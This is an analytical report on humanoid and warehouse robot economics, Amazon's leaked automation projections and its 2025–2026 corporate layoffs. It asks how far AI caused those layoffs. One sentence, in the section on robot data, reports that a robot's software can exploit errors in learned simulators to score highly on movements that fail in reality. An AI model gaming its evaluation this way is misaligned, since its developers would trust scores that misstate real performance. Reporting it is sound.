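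The one-minute assumption is probably too harsh for sorting. If a parcel lands with its barcode facing up, the conveyor may bring it round again without human help. A robot that notices a failed grasp and tries again loses only a few seconds, so recovering from failures can matter as much as succeeding at the first attempt. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations report completion time, recovery from failures, human interventions and safety incidents alongside the success rate. Few of the results in this section include all of these.

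Small tests can't establish high reliability either. As a rule of thumb, if a robot makes n attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 60 perfect grasps, the failure rate could still be 5%. It takes 300 perfect attempts to support a claim of 99% reliability and 3,000 to support 99.9%. A robot handling 300 items an hour would make 3,000 attempts in ten hours. Figure's 200-hour run was long enough to measure even very rare errors, but nobody published a count of them.

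### Price and uptime

Agility has given illustrative prices for Digit 5, its next model, which it plans to sell widely from the end of 2027. Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) put the subscription at about $8,500 a month per robot, including software and maintenance, plus an initial charge of $25,000. Buying a robot would cost about $200,000 before fees. With the initial charge spread over three years, the subscription comes to about $9,200 a month, enough to pay for 306 hours of human work at $30 an hour, or nearly two full-time employees.

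The robot breaks even only if it replaces that many hours, which depends on how long it runs, how fast it works compared with a person, and how much labour its failures use up:

speed needed = monthly cost ÷ (hours run × hourly wage × share of labour saved)

| Hours run per month | Speed needed if it never fails | Speed needed if failures use up a quarter of the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 173 (one shift, five days a week) | 177% of a person's | 236% |
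| 347 (two shifts) | 88% | 118% |
| 600 (20 hours a day) | 51% | 68% |

To pay for itself on a single shift, the robot would have to work much faster than a person, and no published result suggests that Digit can. If it ran almost around the clock, a robot at two-thirds of human speed would pay for itself even with frequent failures. Uptime, the share of time a robot is able to work, is therefore as important as speed, and warehouses that are open at night have an advantage. At the Spanx site in 2024, Digit worked away from people, Crowe wrote in The Robot Report. Agility plans for Digit 5 to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). This should widen the range of jobs it can do.

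Agility is far from profitable. In 2025 it had revenue of $1.78 million, and its cost of sales was 2.5 times as much, according to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's filing. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was only $174,362, Nexithon Technologies found. The company announced orders worth more than $300 million for Digit 5, but they come from one customer with ties to Agility and depend on the robot meeting agreed specifications. Prices could fall as production grows, but given Agility's costs so far, the $8,500 is still a hopeful figure.

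### Will robot data stay scarce?

Sceptics argue that language models improved so quickly because the internet already held an enormous amount of text, whereas someone has to produce data about physical contact. *ActionCodec2* cites a model by the Chinese company Xiaomi that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real robot movement. That is a lot for robotics, but a person has been awake for about as many hours by the age of 17. Amazon could train DeepFleet on 5 million robot-hours only because it already had a huge fleet whose movements it could record. Robots that handle goods could produce data on that scale if companies installed enough of them, but companies won't do that until the robots work well.

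Video of people doing chores may replace some of the data collected from robots. Figure planned to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reported that the robots' success rate at chores had risen sixfold within about a month. A sixfold rise means the robots had been failing at least five times out of six. Still, if the gain holds up on other tasks, it is strong evidence that human video can replace some robot data. However, video shows where the hand goes but not how hard it squeezes.

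Simulation is cheaper still, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. According to NVIDIA, Agility trained Digit's movement controller in NVIDIA's simulator, then ran the same controller in a second simulator. The two calculate contact differently, so a robot whose controller relied on a quirk of the first would stumble in the second. Simulation works well for balance and walking, but soft bags and crumpled packaging are much harder to simulate accurately. Learned simulators, called world models, have the same problem, and *Physical AI* warns that a robot's software can exploit their errors to get a high score for a movement that would fail in reality.

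### Whether software AI speeds up robotics

Optimists also expect AI to do engineers' work, much of which is software, such as Vulcan's hand-written movements. A capable coding agent could write and test alternative movements overnight, search thousands of failure videos for a pattern, or build the simulations used for training. Amazon credited AI with helping to shorten Blue Jay's development to just over a year. If general-purpose models could also learn each new task from a few demonstrations, the savings would be much greater.

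How much AI speeds up robot development depends on how much of the work is software. Suppose a warehouse robot takes 36 months to develop, with 18 months for software and design and 18 months for building, installing and testing the machine. If AI made the first half ten times faster, the project would take 19.8 months, a little over half the original time. Even if the first half took no time at all, 18 months would remain. A company could shorten the rest by reusing hardware, which is another argument for general-purpose robots, since a robot that is already installed could gain a new skill through a software update.

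For now, teaching robots a new task takes a good deal of work on site. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a project to have robots put a bag of accessories into the space left in a package. For this one packing step, the engineers had to refine the hardware, the software, how the robot carried out movements, and the collection of training data. AI could do some of this work, but somebody still had to adjust the equipment and demonstrate the task.

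Hands may be the slowest part to improve, because better software can make better use of a claw but can't give it fingers. Kelleher told Fortune's Diane Brady (2026), in *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*, that GXO was running pilots with five humanoid makers and that a main focus was getting robot hands to move more like human ones. One of the year's advances was a hand that could spread its fingers and close them again.

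GXO's plans give some idea of how quickly a willing buyer expects to adopt humanoids. It may take up to 1,000 from another maker, Apptronik, over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If each robot ran 20 hours a day at half a person's speed, the 1,000 robots would do the work of about 1,700 full-time employees. GXO has 150,000 employees, and Kelleher put turnover in its warehouses at 25% a year. If that rate applied to the whole company, about 37,500 people would leave each year, so GXO could bring in all 1,000 robots without dismissing anyone.

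## The leaked plan to avoid hiring 600,000 people

Amazon's robotics team planned to avoid far more hiring than GXO's 1,000 humanoids would allow. Weise's report in the New York Times made the team's projections public on 21 October 2025.

The team expected robots to let Amazon avoid more than 160,000 American hires by 2027 and more than 600,000 by 2033, though the company aimed to sell twice as many products by 2033. heise online's *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots* also reports a goal of automating 75% of operations and an expected saving of 30 cents per product. AL24 News' *Amazon Plans Major Automation Push to Replace Over 500,000 U.S. Jobs* puts the expected total saving at about $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027.

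To reach 600,000, Amazon would have to go from avoiding about 53,000 hires a year in the three years to 2027 (160,000 in total) to about 73,000 a year over the following six years (440,000 in total). Most of the effect therefore depends on robots that Amazon hadn't yet installed in large numbers.

Much of the coverage described these avoided hires as lost jobs. The Independent's *Amazon ‘plans to replace more than half a million workers with robots’* (2025) opens with Amazon possibly slashing hundreds of thousands of jobs, but its next paragraph describes Amazon avoiding hires. On 28 October Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, that the plan to replace over half a million jobs "may be just the tip of the iceberg". His office's *Letter to Bezos* (2025) also cited the Times for the claim that Bezos had pushed staff to imagine what full automation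 would take. That is evidence of ambition, but it came with no date or budget. The documents didn't make clear whether any current employees faced layoffs.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon said that leaked documents "often paint an incomplete and misleading picture of our plans". It said these appeared to reflect the perspective of a single team and didn't represent its hiring strategy across its operations, now or in future. It also cited the jobs it had created in the United States over the past decade and its plan to fill 250,000 positions for the coming holiday season.

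The point about one team is fair. A robotics team knows what it hopes to build, but other managers decide how many buildings to open, how fast to deliver and how much to spend. Still, Amazon didn't say the projections were wrong or offer its own.

Amazon's representative went further in an interview Fortune (2025) published a month later. Asked whether a warehouse would need fewer people as its robot systems multiplied, the representative said such a building "could have a thousand [employees] or more", and when pressed, "Not less." The representative reasoned that more robots let a building process more orders, which brings more unusual cases and errors for people to sort out, as well as jobs maintaining and managing the machines.

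This doesn't contradict the leaked projections. Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 workers doubles its output and keeps all of them. No one loses a job, but if Amazon would otherwise have opened a second warehouse with another 1,000 people, it has avoided 1,000 hires. The representative expected sales per employee to rise, as did the robotics team.

Critics also objected to the language in the documents, which discussed saying "advanced technology" instead of "automation" or "AI", and "cobot", short for collaborative robot, instead of "robot". Amazon also meant to build an image as a "good corporate citizen" through community work, according to People Matters' *Amazon plans to deploy robots to automate 600,000 human roles*. The company denied telling executives to avoid particular words and said its community projects had nothing to do with automation.

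"Cobot" is a normal engineering term for a machine that can work safely beside people, so it suits Proteus or the STARK arm but not Hercules, which has to stop when an employee comes near. "Advanced technology" could describe almost anything in a warehouse, including a barcode scanner, so a job applicant in Stone Mountain would learn very little from it.

### The workforce that Amazon would otherwise need

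An avoided hire is the difference between two numbers, of which only one will ever exist:

avoided hires = workers needed without the new robots − workers employed with them

Amazon has almost 1.2 million American employees, and People Matters wrote that the company wanted to meet rising demand without adding to its headcount. If the workforce stays at 1.2 million and Amazon has avoided 600,000 hires, it would have needed 1.8 million people without the robots. The 1.8 million is inferred from the published figures. The table sets current sales volume at 1.

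| | Sales volume | American workers | Workers per unit of volume | Change from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | |
| 2033 without the new robots | 2 | 1.8 million | 0.9 million | −25% |
| 2033 with them | 2 | 1.2 million | 0.6 million | −50% |

With the new robots, each item would take a third less labour than in the baseline (0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67) and half as much as now. The baseline already includes a 25% cut in labour per item. If labour per item stayed the same, doubling sales would take 2.4 million people.

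Part of that improvement probably comes from staff whose numbers don't need to double. If the roughly 400,000 managers, clerks and other staff who aren't labourers or operatives stay at that number, the baseline has 1.4 million labourers and operatives in 2033, not far below the 1.6 million that a simple doubling would require. The plan has 800,000, so their labour per item would be 43% below the baseline.

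That target is demanding because the average American site, including delivery stations and older buildings, would have to come close to the 50% that Amazon hoped for at Shreveport.

The plan also assumes growth. If the robots performed as projected but sales rose by only half, Amazon would need about 900,000 American workers (600,000 × 1.5), or 300,000 fewer than it has now. High staff turnover could let Amazon make much of that reduction without layoffs, as it planned to do at Stone Mountain.

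Nobody will be able to check in 2033 how many people Amazon would have hired without automation. Observers can check whether its American workforce stays near 1.2 million while sales double, but that wouldn't settle how much of the result came from robots and how much from better scheduling, larger orders or work passed to contractors.

### Whether the savings add up

The two savings figures imply a number of items:

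$12.6 billion ÷ $0.30 = 42 billion items, or 14 billion a year over three years

Amazon's engineers gave the same figure, more than 14 billion, for the items people stow by hand each year. The match is partly coincidence, since the stowing figure is worldwide and the avoided hires are in the US, but it suggests the number of items is plausible.

The division is valid only if Amazon saves 30 cents on every item from the start of 2025. heise online describes 30 cents as the saving by 2027, so the saving may grow over time. If it were 10 cents in 2025, 20 in 2026 and 30 in 2027, the average would be 20 cents, and $12.6 billion would be the saving on 63 billion items, or 21 billion a year.

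Another check is to compare the projected savings with what workers cost. If the 160,000 avoided jobs accumulate evenly from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027, Amazon does without 80,000 workers on average, or 240,000 years of work over the period. The projected $12.6 billion saving is then $52,500 per year of work. According to *Amazon to Hire Over 300,000 for the Holidays* (2026), the average full-time employee in Amazon's American operations costs the company more than $32 an hour including benefits, or about $67,000 a year. The saving is about four-fifths of that. The difference could be the cost of running the robots, or many of the avoided jobs could be part-time. The figures are roughly consistent with each other, though they could all rest on the same optimistic assumption about what the robots can do.

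Spread over three years, the saving is $4.2 billion a year. That is large in absolute terms but under 4% of what Amazon spends on fulfilment, which came to $56.9 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. (This category covers the whole world and includes customer service and payment processing.)

Amazon doesn't publish the saving per item, but its accounts give a rough indication. In the first half of 2026 its fulfilment expenses were 12.6% higher than a year earlier, while the number of items sold grew by about 16%, so the cost per item fell by about 3%. Shipping costs, which warehouse robots hardly affect, rose about as fast as the number of items. This is consistent with a saving inside warehouses, but exchange rates, fewer office staff and a shift towards cheaper items could all have contributed.

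### Three different figures of 75%

News about Amazon's robots often includes the figure 75%, which can refer to three different things. The leaked goal was to automate 75% of operations. Amazon has also said that robots help with about 75% of its deliveries, and that Vulcan in Spokane and Blue Jay in South Carolina could each handle 75% of item types.

Neither 75% figure measures the share of work done by machines. Suppose a customer orders the paperback from a building where Hercules carries the pods. The order counts towards the 75% of deliveries because a robot moved the pod, even though people unloaded, stowed, picked, packed and delivered the book. If Vulcan can grip paperbacks, the book also counts towards the 75% of item types, even if the building has no Vulcan.

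The leaked goal of automating 75% of operations comes closest to a measure of labour, but "operations" could mean steps in the process, items handled, buildings or hours worked. It can't mean 75% of hours worked by 2033, because if robots took over three-quarters of the work of the 1.4 million labourers and operatives in the baseline, Amazon would avoid more than a million jobs, not 600,000. The team must have meant something narrower or expected to reach 75% later. According to Fortune, Amazon planned to reach it "eventually".

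### Headcount since 2019

The table gives Amazon's worldwide headcount. The figures for 2021 to 2024 are from Stock Analysis' *Amazon.com, Inc. (AMZN)*, a financial data page, and the 2020 figure is calculated from the change that page lists for 2021. The remaining figures are from Amazon's filings.

| Date | Employees | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 798,000 | |
| December 2020 | 1,298,000 | +500,000 |
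| December 2021 | 1,608,000 | +310,000 |
| December 2022 | 1,541,000 | −67,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,525,000 | −16,000 |
| December 2024 | 1,556,000 | +31,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,576,000 | +20,000 |
| June 2026 | 1,595,000 | +19,000 |

Amazon doubled its workforce in the first two years of the pandemic and has barely changed it since. In June 2026 it had 13,000 fewer employees than at the end of 2021. So the worldwide hiring curve was already flat before the robotics team wrote its 2025 strategy to flatten it. The obvious explanation for the lack of growth in 2022 and 2023 is that Amazon had hired too many people during the pandemic. The years since are more informative, because sales have grown quickly with little hiring.

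Nobody publishes a recent count of packages per employee, which would measure this directly. The closest substitute is growth in paid units, the number of items that Amazon and its sellers sell. Amazon reports that growth every quarter, along with its headcount.

| Quarter | Growth in units sold over a year | Growth in employees over a year | Growth in units per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 8% | 3% | 5% |
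| Spring 2025 (Q2) | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Summer 2025 (Q3) | 11% | 2% | 9% |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Early 2026 (Q1) | 15% | 1% | 14% |
| Spring 2026 (Q2) | 17% | 3% | 13% |

To double sales in eight years with the same number of people, Amazon would have to raise units per employee by about 9% a year. It has matched or beaten that rate in each of the last five quarters in the table. Sales are also growing faster than the plan requires. At 12% a year, they would double in about six years, reaching the 2033 volume around 2031.

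The last row makes the company look slightly better than it should. Amazon (2026) noted in its third-quarter results that Prime Day, its annual sale, took place in the second quarter in most large countries in 2026, but entirely in the third quarter in 2025. This moved some orders into the second quarter.

Units per employee is also a poor measure of the effect of robots. Units include digital products such as e-books, which need no warehouse work, and items that sellers ship from their own premises. The count of employees leaves out the contractors who drive many of the vans, so giving them more deliveries raises the ratio without any automation. The corporate layoffs account for about two percentage points of the latest increases in the ratio. If customers order more toothpaste and fewer televisions, the number of units rises faster than the work.

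The larger problem is the baseline, because the number of avoided hires depends on how much less labour each item would have needed anyway. Units grew by about 31% between the springs of 2024 and 2026 (1.12 × 1.17), while the number of employees grew by about 4%. The following example applies both rates to 800,000 American warehouse and transport workers, whose number would have grown to 832,000.

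| Assumed yearly fall in labour per item without new robots | Workers needed in spring 2026 | Avoided hires |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,048,000 | 216,000 |
| 5% | 946,000 | 114,000 |
| 10% | 849,000 | 17,000 |

An analyst who assumed no other improvements could calculate that Amazon avoided 216,000 hires over these two years, already passing its 2027 target. With the same sales and staff figures, an analyst who assumed improvements of 10% a year could conclude that new robots had avoided almost none. Both assumptions are defensible, so the 160,000 would be hard to confirm even if Amazon published every figure it has.

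The worldwide headcount can't directly test a plan for the United States either. Amazon's American workforce was almost 1.2 million in October 2024, and Nusca gave the same figure a year later. These figures fit a flat curve, but one year is a short test of a plan that runs to 2033.

### Holiday hiring

Amazon cited its holiday hiring as evidence against the leaked plan, and that hiring has since increased. The company announced 200,000 holiday jobs in 2019 and 250,000 in 2023 (Fortune, 2023), with a dip to 150,000 in both 2021 and 2022 (Fortune, 2022). The total stayed at 250,000 for three years, then rose 20% in October 2026, when Amazon announced more than 300,000.

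Other American retailers were more cautious. CBS News' *Amazon says it plans to hire 250,000 seasonal workers* reported that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas expected the fewest seasonal jobs since 2009 in 2025, citing automation, tariffs and inflation. The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season* (2026) called Amazon a stand-out in another weak season.

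These totals don't show how many permanent jobs Amazon added. They combine full-time, part-time and seasonal roles without a breakdown, and some of the new workers replace people who have left. In autumn 2025 Amazon set out to fill 250,000 positions, yet its headcount, which excludes temporary staff, fell by 2,000 between the end of September and the end of December.

Heavy seasonal hiring is also compatible with the leaked plan. A robot costs about the same whether it works all year or only in December, so a company has reason to install enough machines for an ordinary month and hire temporary workers for the peak. At Stone Mountain, Amazon intended to rely more on temporary workers as the regular staff shrank. If other converted sites follow that pattern, holiday hiring could grow even as permanent jobs decline.

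But the 2026 increase is some evidence against rapid automation. From 2023 to 2025 Amazon handled growing sales with the same number of holiday hires, which suggests that it needed fewer of them per item. In 2026 it raised the number by 20%, more than units grew in any quarter of the past two years. Faster delivery, a shortage of regular staff or an optimistic sales forecast could explain this, but the robots evidently hadn't removed the need for extra workers at the busiest time of year.

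Amazon is also paying more to hire and keep these workers. Average seasonal pay rose from just over $19 an hour in 2025 to $20 in 2026. From January 2027, seasonal employees who work at least 30 hours a week will be eligible for health insurance from their first day, with plans starting at $5 a week, according to *Amazon to Hire Over 300,000 for the Holidays*. The Straits Times described the benefits as an incentive to stay on after the holidays.

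## Amazon's corporate job cuts of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, while filling 250,000 holiday positions, Amazon began the largest layoff in its history. The first cuts came four months after Andy Jassy's memo forecasting that AI would shrink the office workforce. By the end of January 2026 the company had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts, according to *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* (Soper and Bishop, 2026). It made smaller cuts throughout the rest of 2026.

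### Two large rounds and several small ones

| Date | Jobs cut | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | About 14,000 | Corporate staff across the company |
| 28 January 2026 | About 16,000 | Corporate staff, including retail, devices and AI research |
| 3 March 2026 | At least 100 | Robotics |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed | The artificial general intelligence unit, which builds large AI models |
| Early October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly the stores division, including customer service, seller support and retail engineering |
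| Late October 2026 | About 250 | Devices and services |
| 1 December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources |

The robotics cuts hit the division that designs Amazon's warehouse machines (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*). *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) covers the July round. The early October cuts affected staff in the United States, India and Britain (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). Later that month Amazon cut jobs in its devices unit, shortly after launching new products (Quasim, 2026, *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit*). The trade publication Human Resources Director (2026) covers the December round in *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs*. The table isn't complete, since TechSpot's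 *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit* also mentions small cuts in podcasts and public relations.

In a January 2026 memo to staff, Amazon's head of human resources, Beth Galetti, wrote that regular broad reductions were "not our plan" but that every team would go on making adjustments (Amazon, 2026). The later rounds fit that description. Those after January with published sizes total at most about 2,350 jobs, or 8% of the 30,000, counting 100 for robotics and nearly 1,000 for each of the two rounds reported as "fewer than 1,000".

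The 30,000 cuts equal 8.6% of Amazon's corporate staff in autumn 2025 and 1.9% of its whole workforce. News reports sometimes mixed up the two groups. Michigan Public's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) described the first 14,000 cuts as about 4% of Amazon's workforce, but they were 4% of corporate staff and 0.9% of all employees.

The number of people dismissed is probably below 30,000. Amazon gave most of those affected 90 days to look for another job inside the company and told its recruiters to favour them. It also kept hiring in other areas, but it hasn't published how many of the affected employees found a new position.

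### Whether Amazon cut warehouse jobs

In her October memo, Galetti referred specifically to the corporate workforce. In her January memo, she gave a figure of 16,000 roles "across Amazon" without specifying corporate roles, but Soper and Bishop reported that the company had confirmed these were corporate jobs too. Bensinger's sources also described the robotics jobs as white-collar. Amazon's announcements about these rounds don't mention people who stow, pick or pack.

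Layoff notices can help check such statements. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires large American employers to warn state authorities before a mass layoff. Some notices list job titles, which would directly show the occupations affected, but others don't.

Amazon filed one such notice in Washington State on 2 November 2026, covering 95 workers. KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) reported that they worked in Seattle, Bellevue, Redmond, Sumner and Pasco or from home, but did not give their occupations. Amazon has offices in Seattle, Bellevue and Redmond and warehouses in Sumner and Pasco, so a few of the 95 may have worked in a warehouse, perhaps as managers or engineers. Even if all 95 had been warehouse workers, they would have been about 0.01% of Amazon's roughly 800,000 American labourers and operatives.

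The jobs covered by the notice end between 7 December 2026 and 25 January 2027. Each worker had at least 90 days' warning, so the first to leave must have known by 8 September and the last by 27 October. The notice therefore doesn't cover the December round. An Amazon spokesperson described the 95 cuts as part of reductions the company had already announced. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) applied that remark to the December layoffs, apparently by mistake.

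Some front-line shop employees did lose their workplaces in this period, because Amazon closed its Fresh and Go grocery chains. The closures don't look like machines replacing people, since the Go shops were the more automated of the two chains, with cameras and sensors in place of a checkout.

### What Amazon said about the cause

| Date | Speaker | Explanation | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy, memo | Efficiency gains will reduce corporate staff in the next few years | The expected cause |
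| 28 October 2025 | Galetti, memo | Bureaucracy, management layers, moving resources to the biggest bets | A reason to work faster with fewer layers |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy, call with investors | Culture, and layers left by fast growth | Not the cause, "not right now at least" |
| 28 January 2026 | Galetti, memo | Layers, ownership, bureaucracy | Unmentioned |
| July 2026 | Spokesperson | A sharper focus in AI research | The unit's product |
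| 1 December 2026 | Brad Glasser, spokesperson | A team structure better suited to Amazon's priorities | Unmentioned |

The June memo was more cautious than much of the coverage. Jassy also expected Amazon to need more people in other types of jobs, and wrote, "It's hard to know exactly where this nets out over time" (Fortune, 2025). His forecast, which Chapman (2025) reported for the Associated Press, concerned only corporate staff, but CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce* described the software as "AI robots", which could easily lead a reader to think of warehouses.

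Galetti brought up AI in October to answer a question she expected from staff about why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, and that Amazon therefore needed fewer layers to keep up. This is an argument about competition, and a company could accept it without having any AI tool that does an employee's work. Axios' *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025) accurately called the reference a nod, while CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’* went further than Galetti had.

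Two days after the memo, Jassy told investors that the decision was "not really financially driven" either, adding "It's culture", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Jassy said that a company that grows quickly ends up with more layers, and the people doing the work then lose the power to make decisions they could easily reverse. His denial of a financial motive is hard to reconcile with Galetti's statement that Amazon was shifting resources towards its biggest bets, since moving money between uses is a financial reason.

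His two statements about AI don't contradict each other, because one was a forecast and the other described a particular round of layoffs. But a company can cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. If Amazon's leaders believed in June that they would need fewer office workers within a few years, they had less reason to keep a marginal team in October. Such a layoff wouldn't be "AI-driven" in the sense that software had already taken over the work, but it might not have happened without AI.

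Grace L. wrote that Amazon insisted AI had nothing to do with the December 2026 cuts, but the statement quoted from Glasser is only about team structure and doesn't mention AI. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) more accurately reported that Amazon hadn't said AI directly caused them. That omission is weaker evidence against AI's involvement than a denial would be.

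### Pandemic hiring, management layers and data centres

Amazon still presents the cuts as a correction for its pandemic hiring. In *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, Nickelsburg (2026) reported that explanation and a different one from outside experts, who thought big technology companies were freeing up money for data centres.

Amazon was cutting corporate jobs long before the AI memo. At the start of 2023 Jassy announced just over 18,000 job cuts, most of them in the stores division and human resources. By mid-2025 the total since late 2022 had passed 27,000. Chain Store Age lists several smaller rounds, including hundreds of jobs in cloud computing in April 2024 and about 200 in the North American stores group in January 2025. Including the 30,000 jobs cut since October 2025, Amazon has eliminated more than 57,000 corporate jobs since late 2022, according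 to Vimal (2026), in *Amazon cuts jobs in robotics division amid cost reductions*. Nearly half of those cuts came before the large layoffs that people linked to AI.

Given this history, pandemic hiring is a good explanation for the cuts of 2023 but a weaker one for those of 2025. Amazon was selling far more by 2025, so a staff that was too large in 2021 might have been about right. The explanation is stronger if the surplus was in management, because extra layers of managers don't disappear when sales grow.

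Jassy had started a campaign against layers in 2024, and Galetti presented the October cuts as a continuation of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that they mostly affected middle managers, though without giving a count, and Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) placed the January round in a wider trend of companies targeting managers. A simple formula gives an idea of how many jobs this could account for:

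managers = other staff ÷ (people reporting to each manager − 1)

If each corporate manager at Amazon had six direct reports, about 58,000 of the company's 350,000 corporate employees would be managers and 292,000 would not. With eight reports each, Amazon would need about 42,000 managers, roughly 16,700 fewer. To remove 30,000 jobs this way, Amazon would have to increase the average team from six people to about eleven. The figure of six is an assumption, but the example suggests that fewer layers of management could explain a large part of the cuts, though probably not all of them.

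Management layers and AI aren't entirely separate causes either, because a manager who gets a reliable automatic summary of each team's progress may be able to supervise more people.

The argument that Amazon cut jobs to pay for data centres starts from the size of its capital spending, which TechSpot reported would reach $200 billion in 2026, mostly for AI. The layoffs would cover little of that. If a corporate employee costs $200,000 a year including benefits and shares, cutting 30,000 jobs would save $6 billion a year, enough to pay for about 11 days of the spending.

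The savings matter more for reported profit, because a company spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use the equipment. If Amazon's purchases last eight years on average, $200 billion of spending adds $25 billion to annual costs, and the $6 billion saved on pay would offset almost a quarter of that. After a second year of equal spending, it would offset only about an eighth. So investors worried about profits might welcome the cuts, even though the savings couldn't fund the data centres.

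If spending pressure did contribute, AI caused some of the layoffs without taking over the work of the people laid off. According to Grace L., Microsoft has openly named its rising investment in AI as one reason for its own cuts. Layoffs caused by spending should ease when the building boom ends, but jobs lost to capable software probably would not come back.

### A method for judging such claims

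To decide whether AI replaced the people in a particular layoff, it helps to ask who lost their jobs, which tasks they did, whether a tool now does those tasks, what else changed at the same time, and who gains from the explanation.

Take a team that answers customers' messages:

people needed = messages × minutes per message ÷ minutes each person works

A team that handles a million messages a month, with each message taking six minutes and each person working 130 hours a month, needs about 770 people. If a language model settles 40% of the messages alone, the team needs about 460. It also needs about 460 if the company drops a product and 40% of the messages stop coming. The layoff and the job titles look the same from outside in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowing the number of messages and the share that software settles.

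Companies announcing job cuts tend to name the units affected, not the tasks, so it is easy to misjudge which tasks were involved. "Customer service" might refer to the people who answer messages, the people who write their training material, or the managers of a call centre run by a contractor. A language model could take over much more of the work in some of these jobs than in others.

Amazon had a reason to favor each of its explanations for the job cuts. It sells AI services through its cloud business, so it gains if customers believe that AI makes a large company more efficient. Fortune (2025), in a commentary on the June memo, suggested that Jassy also wanted to publicly nudge parts of the company that were resisting the technology. By October Amazon had a reason to play down AI, because employees who think it is replacing them have good reason not to help introduce it. "Culture" is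 also a convenient explanation, since nobody outside the company can measure it. Amazon's statements may still be true, but they need support from other evidence.

### The method applied to Amazon

Of Amazon's cuts, those of early October 2026 best fit the idea that AI is replacing workers. Customer service, seller support and retail engineering all score high for exposure to AI. Fortune reported in July 2025, based on Jassy's comments, that AI agents were already handling coding, analytics and research at Amazon. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so Jassy's "not right now" from October 2025 is weak evidence about a round a year later. Amazon cut staff in India and Britain as well as the United States, which is some evidence that it was not simply moving the work to a cheaper country.

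Amazon hasn't published how many messages its software settles or how many it received before and after the cuts, so the count from the example above isn't available.

Which units lost jobs is also weak evidence on its own that AI caused the cuts, because Amazon cut many of the same units before it had such tools. In late 2022 it eliminated jobs in devices and books and offered voluntary departures in human resources, and the cuts of early 2023 fell mostly on stores and human resources. In late 2026 it again cut jobs in stores, devices, books and human resources. Either these units keep accumulating staff they don't need, or Amazon gives them lower priority than its newer businesses. Either way, they might have lost jobs without AI.

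The robotics and AI research cuts don't fit well with the idea that technology is replacing workers. Amazon stopped Blue Jay in January and laid off robotics staff in March. A link between the two is plausible but not established, because Business Insider's sources had said that many people from the project moved to other robot work. The spokesperson who confirmed the July cuts said that Amazon was concentrating on fewer AI projects. Both rounds look like changes of priority. The robotics cuts don't show that Amazon has given up on warehouse automation, since it still expected to more than double its number of robot arms during the year.

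| Round | Evidence that AI took over the work | More likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Weak | Management layers, perhaps also spending and expected gains from AI |
| January 2026 | Weak | The same reorganisation, in teams that hadn't finished it |
| March 2026, robotics | Very weak | Changed priorities, perhaps after Blue Jay |
| July 2026, AI research | Very weak | Changed priorities |
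| Early October 2026, stores | Moderate | Unclear, with AI a serious candidate |
| Late October 2026, devices | Weak | Product priorities after a launch |
| December 2026 | Weak to moderate, strongest for human resources | Unclear |

These ratings are judgements, and a list of each team's tasks could change them. The two largest rounds are the most uncertain in number of jobs. If AI took over even a tenth of the 30,000 jobs cut in them, that would be 3,000 jobs, more than in all the later rounds of known size combined.

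### How employers attribute layoffs to AI

Figures for the wider economy rest mostly on what employers say, so they have the same weakness as Amazon's statements. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited an autumn 2025 survey in which Goldman Sachs investment bankers reported that 11% of their corporate clients were laying people off because of AI. The share was about a third among technology, media and telecommunications companies. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, said that week that several large companies had cited AI as a reason for layoffs or hiring pauses.

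The bankers surveyed were describing their clients, so they may have repeated whatever reasons the companies gave them. The 11% is also a share of companies, not of jobs. If 11 clients out of 100 each cut 50 jobs because of AI, and 20 others each cut 1,000 jobs for different reasons, AI would account for 550 of 20,550 job cuts, or under 3%. If the 11 were the large employers, AI could account for most of the cuts. The survey doesn't count employers that use AI to avoid hiring, which could be more common than using it to cut jobs.

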